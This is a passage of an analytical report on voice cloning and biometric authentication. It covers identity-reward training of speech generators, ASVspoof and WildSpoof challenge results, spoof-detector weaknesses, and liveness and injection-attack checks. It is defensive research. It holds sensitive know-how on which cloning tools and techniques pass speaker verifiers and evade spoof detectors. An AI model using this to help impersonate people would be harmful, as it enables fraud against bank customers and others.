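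The last row of the table reflects a difference in purpose. JD.com's developers added reward training to *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* partly because inconsistent voices in the training data might limit how well the model clones voices. Inworld's stated aim in *TTS-1 Technical Report* is to bring the generator closer to human preferences. Both developers want a higher score only if the voice improves. An impersonator would be just as satisfied with a generator that scores higher by exploiting a quirk of the verifier, but the developers would consider it a failure.

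The most important difference for security is that none of the rewards used for SwanVoice, JoyAI-Voice 2.0, TTS-1 and FlexiVoice includes a spoof detector.

FlexiVoice's yes-or-no reward most closely resembles the term an impersonator would optimize, although Chen and colleagues chose it to leave room for emotional speech.

### What "adversarial" can mean

Machine-learning researchers often call training "adversarial" when two models learn by competing. The GANs that generate handwriting work this way, and so do some speech generators. *Style-Bert-VITS2*, the documentation for a modified version of the open speech generator Bert-VITS2, describes a generator that learns alongside several discriminators, which are networks trained to distinguish real speech from generated speech.

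A discriminator does much the same task as a spoof detector, which is to distinguish real speech from fake. Competitive training is therefore more like trying to pass a spoof detector than trying to pass a verifier. However, these discriminators exist only to train the generator, and users don't need them to produce speech.

In security research, adversarial training often means strengthening a defence by training it on attacks. Developers of spoof detectors do something similar when they train them on cloned speech. Using a verifier as an identity reward does not strengthen it, because it is never trained on the clones it scores.

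The claim about identity rewards relies on another meaning of "adversarial", in which a generator learns to get better results from a fixed verifier. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2025) uses the word this way when it describes tuning a speech generator on the outputs of verifiers, spoof detectors or quality models as "a form of black-box adversarial training". "Black-box" means that the generator's training uses only scores or decisions, not gradients.

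SwanVoice's reward training meets that definition because it uses only the verifier's scores. The video method IPRO uses more information, because it passes ArcFace's gradient back to the generator. The label describes the technique accurately, but it doesn't imply that the developer wants to defeat an authentication system or that the trained model could defeat one.

### A database of deliberate attacks

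ASVspoof is a series of research challenges on detecting fake speech. For its fifth edition, the organisers asked specialists in speech generation to build fakes that would severely test verifiers and spoof detectors. The edition's database draws on audiobook recordings of about 2,000 volunteers and contains fakes made with 32 attack methods.

Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) describe three steps in the work in an earlier paper with the same short title. First, one group of contributors built speech generators, and the organisers used the fakes to train stand-ins for the systems an attacker would face. A second group then built other generators, tested cloned voices against the stand-ins and tuned the generators on the results. Finally, this group used the tuned generators to clone new speakers, and these clones went into the data for developing and testing defences.

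The stand-ins included a verifier based on ECAPA-TDNN, three spoof detectors and a model that estimates sound quality. The organisers assumed that a real attacker could not access the operator's systems and would use openly available stand-ins. Contributors received scores through an online platform and chose how many rounds to do.

This process has a lot in common with training with a commercial identity reward. In both cases, developers use a fixed verifier's feedback on cloned voices to improve the next version of the generator. They tune it on one set of speakers and then clone others, and they don't need access to the verifier that a bank uses.

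The clearest difference is that ASVspoof contributors could see how their fakes did against spoof detectors as well as a verifier, and they aimed to raise the error rates of both. A commercial developer typically gets feedback on likeness, word accuracy and perhaps sound quality.

Rewarding sound quality could indirectly make a clone somewhat harder to detect. Wang and colleagues found that fakes with higher estimated quality were generally harder to detect, though there were large exceptions, including fakes with audible flaws that misled the detectors. A quality reward is still a poor substitute for feedback from a spoof detector.

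In another respect, the commercial loop is more intensive than the ASVspoof work, because a program repeatedly scores each group of samples and adjusts the generator automatically. The ASVspoof contributors mostly experimented with different versions. Wang and colleagues show results for three of the five contributors, who raised the stand-ins' error rates. One kept the version that did best against the verifier, another kept the one that did best against the spoof detectors, and the third changed the design by hand and compared the results.

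Wang and colleagues call the contributors' use of the stand-ins "modest" and suggest the cost of tuning as a likely reason. It was also unclear how to change a generator to raise error rates, since most generators learn to maximise some measure of quality. Identity rewards automate this step for the verifier, although developers use them to improve likeness.

Success against spoof detectors did not guarantee success against a verifier. The generator chosen for its results against the detectors gave the organisers' baseline verifier an equal error rate (EER) of only 2.13%, compared with 1.88% for ordinary strangers. This is a single case, but it fits the distinction between sounding like a particular person and sounding genuine.

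An identity reward trains a generator on a verifier's feedback, as the deliberate attackers did, but more systematically. This training leaves out the spoof detector, so it can fairly be called "adversarial training against a verifier", but "adversarial training against authentication" is too broad for any system that has other checks.

### What a small gain could do at the threshold

Developers usually report gains of a few hundredths in average similarity. Whether that matters to an operator depends on how close the clones' scores already are to the threshold.

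In an invented example, a generator's clones have an average similarity score of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.08, and the scores follow a bell curve. The share of clones above the threshold is

$$P(accepted)=1-\Phi\left(\frac{\tau-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where *μ* is the average, *σ* is the standard deviation and *Φ* gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. At a threshold of 0.65, the fraction is 0.05 divided by 0.08, or 0.625, and the verifier accepts about 27% of the clones. If an identity reward raises the average to 0.63, the fraction falls to 0.25 and acceptance rises to about 40%.

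The same gain has much less effect when the threshold is far from the average.

| Threshold | Accepted at an average of 0.60 | Accepted at an average of 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| 0.65 | 26.6% | 40.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.6% | 1.7% |

At 0.45, the verifier already accepts nearly every clone, so the reward can add little. At 0.80, acceptance almost triples but remains rare.

A gain of 0.03 is realistic. Maslov and colleagues measured that gain on a held-out verifier, and FlowTTS-GRPO's gains were similar. If only half of it carried over to the customer's enrolment recording, acceptance at 0.65 would rise to 33% instead of 40%.

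The example also assumes that training does not change the spread of the scores. If the standard deviation fell to 0.05 while the average rose to 0.63, the verifier would accept about 34% of the clones. Readers could work out the effect on a real system only if developers published the full distribution of scores or acceptance rates at stated thresholds.

### Cloned voices passed verifiers long before identity rewards

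A serious objection to the claim is that an impersonator may not need an identity reward. Synthetic voices fooled verifiers decades before developers began using GRPO. De Leon and colleagues describe an early experiment by Masuko and colleagues, in which a verifier accepted none of the human impostors but more than 70% of attempts with 20 synthetic voices. When Masuko and colleagues later had the verifier measure pitch as well, its acceptance of synthetic speech fell to 32%, but it also accepted 1.8% of human impostors.

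De Leon and colleagues ran a larger test in 2010. They synthesized the voices of 283 people who had read newspaper texts aloud, using between 73 seconds and 27 minutes of speech per person. Their verifier had an equal error rate of 0.4% with human speakers. At the same threshold, it accepted 254 of the 283 synthetic voices, or 90%.

The generator was a statistical model that learned to fit recordings of speech, and its training did not use a verifier. The conditions favoured the fakes, because the recordings were clean and all came from the same collection. Both the generator and the verifier were much simpler than today's. Still, the result shows that a generator trained only to imitate recordings can learn enough about a voice to pass a verifier.

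In the more recent ASVspoof 5, the baseline verifier's highest EER, 49.8%, came from an old technique that joins short pieces of the target's real recordings. As in the PartialSpoof test, much of the audio given to the verifier really was the target's voice.

### Hong and colleagues' test of modern cloning tools

More recently, Hong, Jiang and colleagues at Hong Kong Polytechnic University and WeBank, a Chinese online bank, measured how often a verifier accepts voice clones made with openly available tools (*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, 2026).

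The researchers chose 25 men and 25 women from a collection of Mandarin recordings and used 20 minutes of each person's speech to train three tools. GPT-SoVITS and Bert-VITS2 turn text into speech, while RVC converts one person's speech into another person's voice. Each tool then produced 1,000 minutes of cloned speech, 20 for each person.

The verifier was an ECAPA-TDNN network with its threshold set for a false acceptance rate of 0.01%, the limit NIST sets for ordinary impostors. The results for the three tools are listed below in order of similarity.

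| Average similarity of clones | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| 0.558 | 43.1% |
| 0.598 | 56.2% |
| 0.679 | 82.7% |

Hong and colleagues give 0.6 to 0.8 as the typical range for two genuine recordings of one person, so the best clones scored well within it. A threshold meant to accept only one in 10,000 strangers accepted between two-fifths and four-fifths of the clones.

Across the three tools in the table, acceptance rises by about 3.3 percentage points for every 0.01 increase in average similarity. At that rate, a gain of 0.03 would add about ten points, slightly less than in the invented example. But the tools differ in many other ways, so this pattern cannot show what an identity reward would do to any one of them.

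The abstract overstates what the team tested. It says cloning can "easily bypass commercial speaker verification systems", but the experiment section describes only one verifier, an ECAPA-TDNN model that Hong and colleagues trained themselves on VoxCeleb. That design is common, and a commercial product might do no better, but the experiment does not show this. The abstract also refers to "very small samples", although the tools received 20 minutes of speech per person. Few impersonators would have that much clean audio of a private individual, but it would be easy to find for a podcaster or politician.

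The acceptance rates are harder to interpret because the paper does not report how many genuine Mandarin recordings the verifier accepted at this threshold, or how many comparisons the team used to set it. Strangers in the Mandarin collection might also score differently from strangers in VoxCeleb. The clones and the genuine recordings presumably shared the collection's recording conditions, which could have raised their similarity.

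Hong and colleagues separately tested a spoof detector that they had trained on genuine speech and on clones from the same three tools. Its EER was 0.83% on new speakers when the clones came from those tools, but it rose to 24.84% on speech from eight other generators.

The second test had only 157 real and 169 synthetic utterances, and most of the synthetic ones came from generators that are closed or available only as demonstrations. A change of language probably does not explain the increase. On two English test sets from the 2021 ASVspoof challenge, the same detector had EERs of 3.48% and 4.59%. Those sets also contain fakes from older generators outside its training data, so the detector worked on some unfamiliar generators but failed on others.

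Hong and colleagues attribute many of the failures to newer generators that produce natural rhythm and breathing, and to a detector that had learned to recognize a narrow set of flaws. Adding background noise to the test recordings also raised the EER from 0.83% to 16.24%, but adding distortions to the detector's training data brought it down to 2.55%.

A new generator can get past a spoof detector because its flaws differ from those the detector was trained on, even if the generator's developer never used a verifier or spoof detector in training. The release of a capable new generator may therefore matter more to an operator than whether its developer used an identity reward.

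### Whether those tools used identity rewards

Hong and colleagues' results would be the strongest evidence for the objection if all three tools had been trained without a verifier. Public documentation makes this likely, but the paper does not confirm it or give the tools' versions or training objectives.

- *GPT-SoVITS* does not mention an identity reward in its documentation. Its v2Pro versions do load an ERes2Net speaker-verification model, but the documentation does not explain whether this model describes the voice to the generator or scores the result.
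- Bert-VITS2 learns by competing with discriminators, according to the account in *Style-Bert-VITS2*. The account mentions a discriminator built on WavLM, which judges whether speech is real and does not compare speakers. It describes no identity reward.
- RVC is "based on VITS", an earlier speech generator, according to RVC-Project's *Retrieval-based-Voice-Conversion*. Its documentation does not list the training losses.

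Documentation can omit parts of the training, so it is weaker evidence than the 2010 experiment, where De Leon and colleagues describe how they trained the generator. That experiment alone shows that a generator can pass a verifier without an identity reward. Hong and colleagues show that modern tools can pass one at a strict threshold, probably also without that reward.

ASVspoof 5 also suggests that other choices can matter more than tuning on a verifier. In its evaluation data, a generator that its contributors had tuned on a verifier gave the baseline verifier an EER of 21.1%. Three ready-made generators, trained on large outside datasets, gave it EERs between 31.9% and 44.6%. Wang and colleagues do not say whether those three were originally trained with a verifier, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of more data from that of an identity loss.

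### The missing before-and-after comparison

An identity reward may still make a difference even though an impersonator can manage without one. Testing this would require comparing how often a verifier, set to a threshold suitable for authentication, accepts clones from the same generator before and after a developer adds the reward.

F5R-TTS, FlowTTS-GRPO and RAWD-TTS contain the clearest before-and-after experiments on identity rewards for voices, but they report average similarity rather than acceptance rates. FlexiVoice does report acceptance rates, but these are inconclusive because they also reflect its emotional training and come from the verifier that provided the reward.

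Among studies of attacks, ASVspoof 5 is the closest to this training. Wang and colleagues plot the error rates of the stand-in verifier and spoof detectors over successive rounds of tuning. The plots show equal error rates rather than acceptance rates at a strict threshold. The contributors were also comparing different stages and designs of their generators, so part of the increase in error rates may come from longer or better training.

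## What anti-spoofing challenges show about detecting generated voices

An operator needs a good spoof detector to catch cloned voices that pass the verifier. Developers' own tests of spoof detectors are hard to interpret because the results depend on which fakes the developers choose. For example, Hong and colleagues trained a detector that did well on three familiar generators but badly on eight others. Public challenges allow a fairer comparison because every entrant works with the same recordings.

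### How a challenge works

The organisers first release genuine and fake recordings with labels, and entrants use them to build their systems. Later the organisers release a larger set without labels. The fakes in this set come from other generators, so a system must learn more than the flaws of the training fakes. Each entrant returns a score for every recording, and the organisers calculate the error rates. In ASVspoof 5, entrants could first test their systems on part of the final data up to four times a day, but they could submit scores for the whole set only once.

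The ASVspoof series grew out of a 2013 conference session. Its first challenge, in 2015, covered synthetic speech and converted voices, and the 2017 edition covered replayed recordings. *An Overview of Voice Conversion and its Challenges* (2020) describes the 2019 edition as a larger collection with all three kinds of fake, including some from the best entries in voice-conversion contests. That edition was the first to include fakes made with neural networks. In 2021 the organisers added the effects of transmission and compression. According to Wang and colleagues, the earlier databases drew on about 100 speakers in studio conditions, while ASVspoof 5 drew on far more volunteers, who used their own equipment.

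### What the scores mean

Earlier editions ranked spoof detectors by equal error rate (EER). The organisers of ASVspoof 5 replaced it as the main measure because an operator has to set the threshold in advance, and because the two kinds of error are not equally serious. They now use a detection cost function (DCF):

$$DCF(\tau)=\beta P_{miss}(\tau)+P_{fa}(\tau)$$

Here *τ* is the detector's threshold, *P*<sub>miss</sub> is the share of genuine recordings it rejects and *P*<sub>fa</sub> is the share of fakes it accepts. The organisers assume that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting a genuine recording. This gives

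$$\beta=\frac{1}{10}\cdot\frac{0.95}{0.05}=1.9$$

Genuine recordings are so much more common that rejecting 1% of them costs almost twice as much as accepting 1% of the fakes.

Spoofing-robust verification has three kinds of error, because a system can also accept another person's genuine speech. For this task the organisers use the architecture-agnostic detection cost function (a-DCF), which needs only a final score and therefore works for any design:

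$$a\text{-}DCF(\tau)=\alpha P_{miss}(\tau)+(1-\gamma)P_{fa,non}(\tau)+\gamma P_{fa,spf}(\tau)$$

*P*<sub>miss</sub> is now the share of genuine customers the system rejects, *P*<sub>fa,non</sub> is the share of strangers it accepts, and *P*<sub>fa,spf</sub> is the share of fakes it accepts. The organisers assume that about 94% of attempts come from genuine customers, 1% from strangers and 5% from fakes, which makes *α* about 1.58 and *γ* about 0.84.

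Suppose a system rejects 2% of customers and accepts 1% of strangers and 5% of fakes. Its a-DCF is 0.032 + 0.002 + 0.042, or about 0.075. If the same system accepted 70% of fakes, its a-DCF would be about 0.62.

| Value | DCF of a spoof detector | a-DCF of a spoofing-robust verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No errors | No errors |
| 0.1 | For example, both error rates at 3.4% | For example, all three error rates at 3.9% |
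| 1 | No better than accepting every recording | No better than accepting every attempt |

These scores are costs, so they don't directly show what share of fakes a system accepts. A system with an a-DCF of 0.1 could accept anywhere from none of the fakes to 12% of them. The published rankings also use each system's minimum cost, which the organisers find by picking the best threshold after seeing the correct answers. An operator can't do this, so the rankings are somewhat optimistic.

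### ASVspoof 5: baselines and best entries

Wang and colleagues published their evaluation of the 53 participating teams in April 2026. The challenge had one task for spoof detectors alone and one for spoofing-robust verification. In the closed condition of each task, entrants could train only on specified data. In the open condition, they could also use outside data and foundation models, which are large networks already trained on huge amounts of speech. Wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM were common choices.

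The exact scores come from the 2024 summary by Wang and colleagues. The organisers provided baselines only for the closed condition.

| Task and condition | Best baseline | Best entry |
|---|---|---|
| Spoof detection, closed | 0.711 (EER 29.1%) | 0.244 (EER 8.6%) |
| Spoof detection, open | – | 0.075 (EER 2.6%) |
| Spoofing-robust verification, closed | 0.574 | 0.281 |
| Spoofing-robust verification, open | – | 0.076 |

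The baseline detectors, RawNet2 and AASIST, had done well on earlier ASVspoof data but did poorly on the newer data, which shows how quickly a good detector can become outdated. The best entries made far fewer errors, especially when they used foundation models.

The verification results also depended heavily on the spoof detector. The organisers' own verifier, an ECAPA-TDNN with no spoof detector, had an a-DCF of 0.687. Adding the AASIST spoof detector reduced this only to 0.681. The leading teams used one or two verifiers but between 3 and 12 spoof detectors, which suggests they expected to gain more from better detection than from better speaker matching.

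The best open-condition entry combined 12 spoof detectors with one verifier. At the weights above, its a-DCF of 0.076 means it accepted at most 9% of the fakes at its best threshold. Running 12 detectors on every call could take a lot of compute, but the simpler fifth-placed entry, which did not combine several systems for the same task, did not do much worse, with an a-DCF of 0.141.

### Which fakes were hardest to detect

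In the closed condition, the hardest attack to detect was MaryTTS, an old system that joins short pieces of real recordings. Two recent generators that clone a voice from a short sample were among the easiest. A detector that works on modern clones may therefore miss older techniques.

The order changed in the open condition, where MaryTTS was one of the easiest attacks to detect. The hardest was YourTTS, an openly available voice-cloning model that the database contributors used as released. Its DCF among the better half of the entries was 0.33, more than four times the best entry's overall DCF.

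Seven of the 16 attacks in the final data were adversarial: contributors had processed the fakes further to mislead the spoof detector, the verifier or both. In the closed condition, processing aimed at spoof detectors made them perform substantially worse on one voice-cloning attack. Processing aimed at verifiers harmed stand-alone detectors less but raised the median a-DCF in the verification task by more than 0.1. The best closed-condition detector, however, performed better on two of the processed attacks than on the unprocessed versions.

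For detectors that used foundation models, adversarial fakes were still generally harder to detect than ordinary ones, but the difference was much smaller. This is encouraging for operators. However, the contributors had tuned their attacks on older detectors such as AASIST and RawNet2, so the results don't show how well the newer detectors would withstand attacks tuned on them.

### The effect of audio compression

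The organisers also compressed some of the genuine and fake recordings, since speech often passes through a telephone network or a social media site before anyone checks it. Detection was hardest on audio compressed with Encodec, which uses a neural network to compress and rebuild sound. In the closed condition, the best entry had a DCF of 0.35 on this audio and the next-best had 0.55. In the open condition, the median for the better half of the entries was 0.26, compared with less than 0.2 for other kinds of compression.

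Neural compression is a particular problem for detectors because it rebuilds speech in much the same way as the last stage of many speech generators. It can leave genuine speech with the same traces that detectors use to identify fakes. Wang and colleagues conclude that these traces may no longer be reliable evidence of fake speech, and that researchers may need to reconsider what counts as fake. Neural speech enhancement could raise the same question.

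Conventional narrow-band codecs, which keep only the frequencies typical of telephone calls, were the next most difficult. The verification task simulated telephone calls and left out Encodec, so the best a-DCF of 0.076 does not include Encodec's effect.

### Good scores with an unusable threshold

An operator needs a detector whose scores have a stable meaning, so that a threshold chosen in advance still works on new recordings. Researchers call this calibration. To test it, the organisers also calculated each detector's actual DCF, using a threshold that follows from the assumed costs and share of fakes:

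$$\tau_{Bayes}=-\log(\beta)\approx-0.64$$

Several of the best detectors failed this test. The winning open-condition entry had a minimum DCF of 0.075 but an actual DCF of 1.0. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, all above the threshold of −0.64, so it accepted every recording. The third-placed entry was better calibrated, with a minimum DCF of 0.094 and an actual DCF of 0.138.

This problem is fairly easy to fix. If *y* is a score between 0 and 1 that represents a probability, the program can replace it with

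$$\log\frac{y}{1-y}$$

A score of 0.2 then becomes about −1.39, which is below the threshold, so the detector rejects the recording. Wang and colleagues applied this formula to the winning entry and greatly reduced its detection cost. The entry already separated genuine speech from fakes well, but an operator who used its raw scores with the preset threshold would have had no protection.

### Detectors on unfamiliar data

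After the challenge, the organisers invited the developers of the top five open-condition detectors to test them on other datasets, and four agreed. The table shows the range of EERs for these four detectors.

| Test data | Lowest EER | Highest EER |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% | 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone task | 13.1% | 25.6% |
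| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake task | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| In-the-Wild, celebrities and politicians | 6.9% | 14.7% |

The detectors made more errors on fakes from 2015 and 2019 than on those in the newer challenge, so better speech generation cannot explain the increase in errors. Wang and colleagues attribute it to overfitting, in which a detector learns features of one dataset that do not help it detect fakes in others.

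More varied training data helped only partly. The organisers trained one detector on different combinations of ASVspoof data and tested it on 14 datasets. Its pooled EER was 15.2% with the best single training set and 12.7% with the best combination. With that combination, its EER on individual test sets still ranged from 1.6% to 25.9%. An operator therefore can't use one benchmark, even a large one, to infer a detector's error rate on the operator's own calls.

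### WildSpoof: generators and verifiers in one challenge

The WildSpoof Challenge, whose results appeared at the end of 2025 ahead of a 2026 conference, had one track for speech generators and one for spoofing-robust verifiers. According to the WildSpoof Challenge's *Challenge Description*, the organisers designed the tracks so that each could test the other. The *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Wu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) barred teams from entering both tracks. The main dataset, SpoofCeleb, uses celebrity speech with everyday background noise instead of audiobook recordings.

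The final test for verifiers combined SpoofCeleb and two earlier challenge datasets with new speech from the generator track. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the University of Zurich's entry, a system trained on SpoofCeleb and another set of celebrity recordings. Its a-DCF was 0.04 on SpoofCeleb, but 0.19 on the generator entrants' speech and 0.40 on ASVspoof 5.

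Unfamiliar data is only part of the explanation, because ASVspoof 5 is difficult even for systems trained on it. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an a-DCF of about 0.13 on SpoofCeleb and 0.60 on ASVspoof 5 for the same design, trained separately on each dataset. Other designs do much better on ASVspoof 5. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.196 for a system whose parts were trained together to reduce the a-DCF.

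Early results can be misleading. In the WildSpoof Challenge, the a-DCF of a related system by some of the same researchers worsened from 0.052 on the data for monitoring progress to 0.216 on the final data, as Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues (2026) report in *Joint Optimization of ASV and CM tasks*.

A spoofing-robust system trained on the wrong data can perform worse than an ordinary verifier. *SpoofCeleb* (2024) reports an a-DCF, where lower is better, above 0.49 for a verifier with no protection against fakes. A spoofing-robust system trained on other data scored 0.9998, so no threshold made it noticeably better than accepting everyone. After training on SpoofCeleb, its score fell to 0.290.

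The choice of foundation model can reduce this problem considerably. *BUT Systems for WildSpoof Challenge* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes several spoof detectors trained only on SpoofCeleb. One based on WavLM had an EER of 0.06% on SpoofCeleb and 11.9% on development data from ASVspoof 5. Replacing WavLM with a larger model trained on general audio as well as speech reduced the ASVspoof 5 EER to 1.6%, and simulating unfamiliar recording conditions during training reduced it to 1.2%. However, the development data lacks the adversarial attacks and compressed recordings found in the final ASVspoof 5 test.

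Some researchers are trying audio language models, which can analyse a recording and answer questions about it in text. In *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification*, Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues (2026) tested how well two such models could classify ASVspoof 5 recordings as the right speaker, another speaker or a fake. Without further training, the models were right 28% and 44% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. After training on the task, both reached about 85%, and the best version had an a-DCF of 0.19 on a sample of 20,000 pairs.

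### The generator that was hardest to detect

The evaluation plan for the generator track called for measuring sound quality, word accuracy and speaker similarity, without ranking the generators. The published results also include the a-DCFs of three verifier-track systems tested on each generator's speech. A high a-DCF means the verifier performed poorly, so the fakes were difficult to reject.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Yet Challenging to Detect* that their Ant Group generator had the highest a-DCF against all three. The table identifies the other generators by team number.

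| Generator | Speaker similarity | a-DCF, verifier A | a-DCF, verifier B | a-DCF, verifier C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group | 0.280 | 0.158 | 0.523 | 0.256 |
| T06 | 0.478 | 0.153 | 0.379 | 0.229 |
| T01 | 0.256 | 0.045 | 0.178 | 0.113 |
| T02 | 0.351 | 0.047 | 0.123 | 0.113 |
| T03 | 0.478 | 0.045 | 0.029 | 0.113 |
| T07 | 0.290 | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.113 |
| T04 | 0.232 | 0.042 | 0.027 | 0.110 |

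Verifier C has the same a-DCF, 0.113, for four generators, probably because the metric also counts errors on human speech. The verifier may have rejected nearly all the generators' fakes, leaving only its errors on human speech.

Verifier B was the best of the three against several generators but the worst against Ant Group's. Its a-DCF of 0.523 there means that, at the challenge's weights, it accepted at most 62% of those fakes. By the same calculation, verifier A accepted at most 19%. An operator's choice of verifier therefore made a large difference, but results on the easier generators would have been a poor basis for choosing.

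A high similarity score was neither necessary nor sufficient for getting past the detection systems. T03 and T06 had almost the same similarity score, the highest in the track, but T06 was the second-hardest generator to detect and T03 was among the easiest. Ant Group's entry was the hardest to detect, even though its similarity score was much lower than theirs. The generators differ in many other ways (T03 also got about a third of its words wrong), so the table can't isolate the effect of likeness.

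Sun and colleagues at Ant Group present the result as a sign of exceptional naturalness, but the track's automatic ratings do not support this. Their generator scored second-lowest of the seven entries on one rating, at 3.20, and lowest on the other. Detectors can evidently miss fakes for reasons largely unrelated to how natural the fakes sound.

### Have these challenges tested identity rewards?

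Neither ASVspoof 5 nor WildSpoof identifies any of its generators as trained with an identity reward. The ASVspoof 5 organisers name the generators but don't list their training losses, so some of the ready-made ones may have been trained using a verifier before the challenge. The contributors' tuning on stand-in systems is only roughly equivalent to training with an identity reward.

The description of Ant Group's entry includes no identity reward and mentions reinforcement learning only as future work. WildSpoof's rules do not require entrants to disclose whether they used a verifier in training. Entrants who use a ready-made generator must train it on the challenge data as a last step, which could change the effects of an earlier reward.

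Savelyeva and colleagues mention two newer challenges, one that covers unfamiliar generators and realistic distortions and one that extends to environmental sounds. Luong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR Challenge 2026*, studied the effects of compression, noise and reverberation, with 33 teams and more than 100,000 recordings in several languages.

Challenge results cannot show whether training a generator with an identity reward makes its speech easier or harder to detect without a labelled comparison of its speech before and after that training. Any effect would be indirect and could go in either direction. The same kind of comparison is also missing for verifiers.

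The best challenge results, such as an a-DCF of 0.076 on one collection, are also weak evidence of the error rates to expect with reward-trained generators. Detector performance already varies widely across ordinary generators.

### Retraining detectors on new generators

When new generators appear, defenders can train detectors on the speech they produce. Wang, Ge and Yamagishi (2025), in *Towards Data Drift Monitoring for Speech Deepfake Detection*, tested this on English speech from 54 generators built over about eight years.

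They first looked for a way to notice when fakes start to differ from those a detector already knows. The detector turns every recording into an embedding. For each number in the embedding, the researchers compared its distribution in new fakes with its distribution in a reference collection of fakes:

$$D=\sum_{n}\Delta_n\,\big|F_{new}(s_n)-F_{ref}(s_n)\big|$$

Here the *s*<sub>n</sub> are the values the number can take, in ascending order, and Δ<sub>n</sub> is the gap between *s*<sub>n</sub> and the value before it. *F*<sub>new</sub>(*s*<sub>n</sub>) is the share of new fakes for which the number is at most *s*<sub>n</sub>, and *F*<sub>ref</sub>(*s*<sub>n</sub>) is the same share for the reference fakes. The result is zero if the distributions match and grows as they move apart. The researchers measure drift by adding the results for all the numbers in the embedding.

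Newer generators tended to produce more drift. In a smaller test with one speaker, drift rose for the latest generators even though the strongest detector still had an equal error rate of 0% on all of them. An operator could therefore use drift as a warning before errors become common.

The researchers then trained this detector further on fakes from different groups of generators and an equal amount of genuine speech. Its EER on the newest group was 6.42% before this training, and the table shows the EER afterward.

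| Source of the additional fakes | With half an hour of fakes | With four hours | With eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest generators | 6.38% | 5.92% | 3.99% |
| Second-newest group | 6.37% | 3.22% | 1.52% |
| Newest group | 6.35% | 2.23% | 0.57% |

Training the detector on eight hours of speech from the newest generators removed about nine-tenths of its errors, but training on half an hour made almost no difference. The 0.57% EER is favourable to the detector because the same generators produced the training and test fakes, and some voices may have appeared in both. Training on the second-newest group of generators is a better test of how the detector handles ones it has never encountered. This still reduced the EER to 1.52%, possibly because the two groups use similar techniques.

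Results from WildSpoof support the same conclusion. Wang reports in *Unification of speech deepfake detection and speaker privacy protection* that a baseline built on 2019 data did poorly, newer data improved it, and a foundation model for detecting fake speech improved it much further.

Retraining a detector on a new generator's fakes works best when defenders can run the generator themselves. They can produce eight hours of speech from an openly released model soon after it appears, but they may have only a few samples from a private model. If someone modifies a public generator, its fakes may differ from those in the detector's training data. Until the operator has collected enough new fakes, retrained the detector and checked its threshold, the old error rates may not apply.

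## What liveness checks test and what a better likeness does not provide

A liveness check, unlike a spoof detector, tests whether a living person is at the sensor. Slides from CITeR (2025), a US biometrics research centre, present comparison and liveness as separate questions. They quote a 2001 article by Denning, who argued that biometrics depend on liveness, not secrecy. Anyone can photograph a face in the street, so a system is safe only if it rejects a copy of the face when the owner is absent.

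An identity reward trains a generator only on how closely its output matches a reference face. ArcFace computes that similarity score from the images alone, so the reward contains no information about whether a living person is in front of a camera.

### What each check measures

Liveness checks for faces are either passive or active, depending on what the user has to do (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026, *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*). A passive check analyses a photograph or video that the user has already taken and estimates whether the camera recorded a live face or an object such as a printed photograph, a screen or a mask. An active check requires the user to do something in real time, such as blink or turn their head, and measures whether the response matches the instruction.

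The ISO standard separates voluntary responses from involuntary ones and does not use the term "active", according to another presentation by CITeR (2025). Voluntary responses include smiling at a given moment or saying randomly chosen words, while a pupil's reaction to a change in light is involuntary. According to *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022), some banking apps change the colour of the phone's screen during the check, which gives the app something to measure without asking the user to move. Special hardware can add other measurements. The iPhone X, for example, projects a pattern onto the face and records depth as well as an ordinary image.

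All these checks depend on the data having come from the camera. Injection-attack detection tests whether it did. In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta of the testing company CLR Labs says the attack happens between the capture of the data and its processing. Carta says good liveness checks easily recognise a fake shown on a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera.

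NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, the part of its guidelines about enrolling new users, lists several checks a defender can use. Software can look for a virtual camera, an emulated phone or a phone with its built-in restrictions removed. The server can authenticate the sensor, and the operator can analyse the submitted files for traces of manipulation, as a spoof detector does. The device and sensor checks test where the data came from, so their results don't depend on whose face it shows.

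### How much a closer likeness can add

Liveness tests measure two basic error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks classified as genuine, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users classified as attacks. *A Novel Active Solution for Two-Dimensional Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) matches APCER with the false acceptance rate of ordinary biometric tests and BPCER with their false rejection rate. Researchers often report the average of APCER and BPCER, called ACER.

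None of these measures includes the verifier. For a complete system, testers use the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of impersonation attempts that the system accepts as the target person. If an attempt has to pass both the liveness check and the verifier, then

$$IAPAR=APCER\times P(\text{verifier accepts}\mid\text{liveness check accepts})$$

If a liveness check wrongly accepts 5% of attacks and the verifier accepts 60% of those, the system's IAPAR is 3%. A better likeness that raises the verifier's acceptance rate to 80% would raise the IAPAR to 4%. Even a perfect likeness could raise it only to 5%, because the liveness check still stops the other 95% of attacks.

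An identity reward directly affects only the second factor. If a system has no liveness check or spoof detector, the first factor is 1 and the outcome depends entirely on the verifier.

### The testing standards

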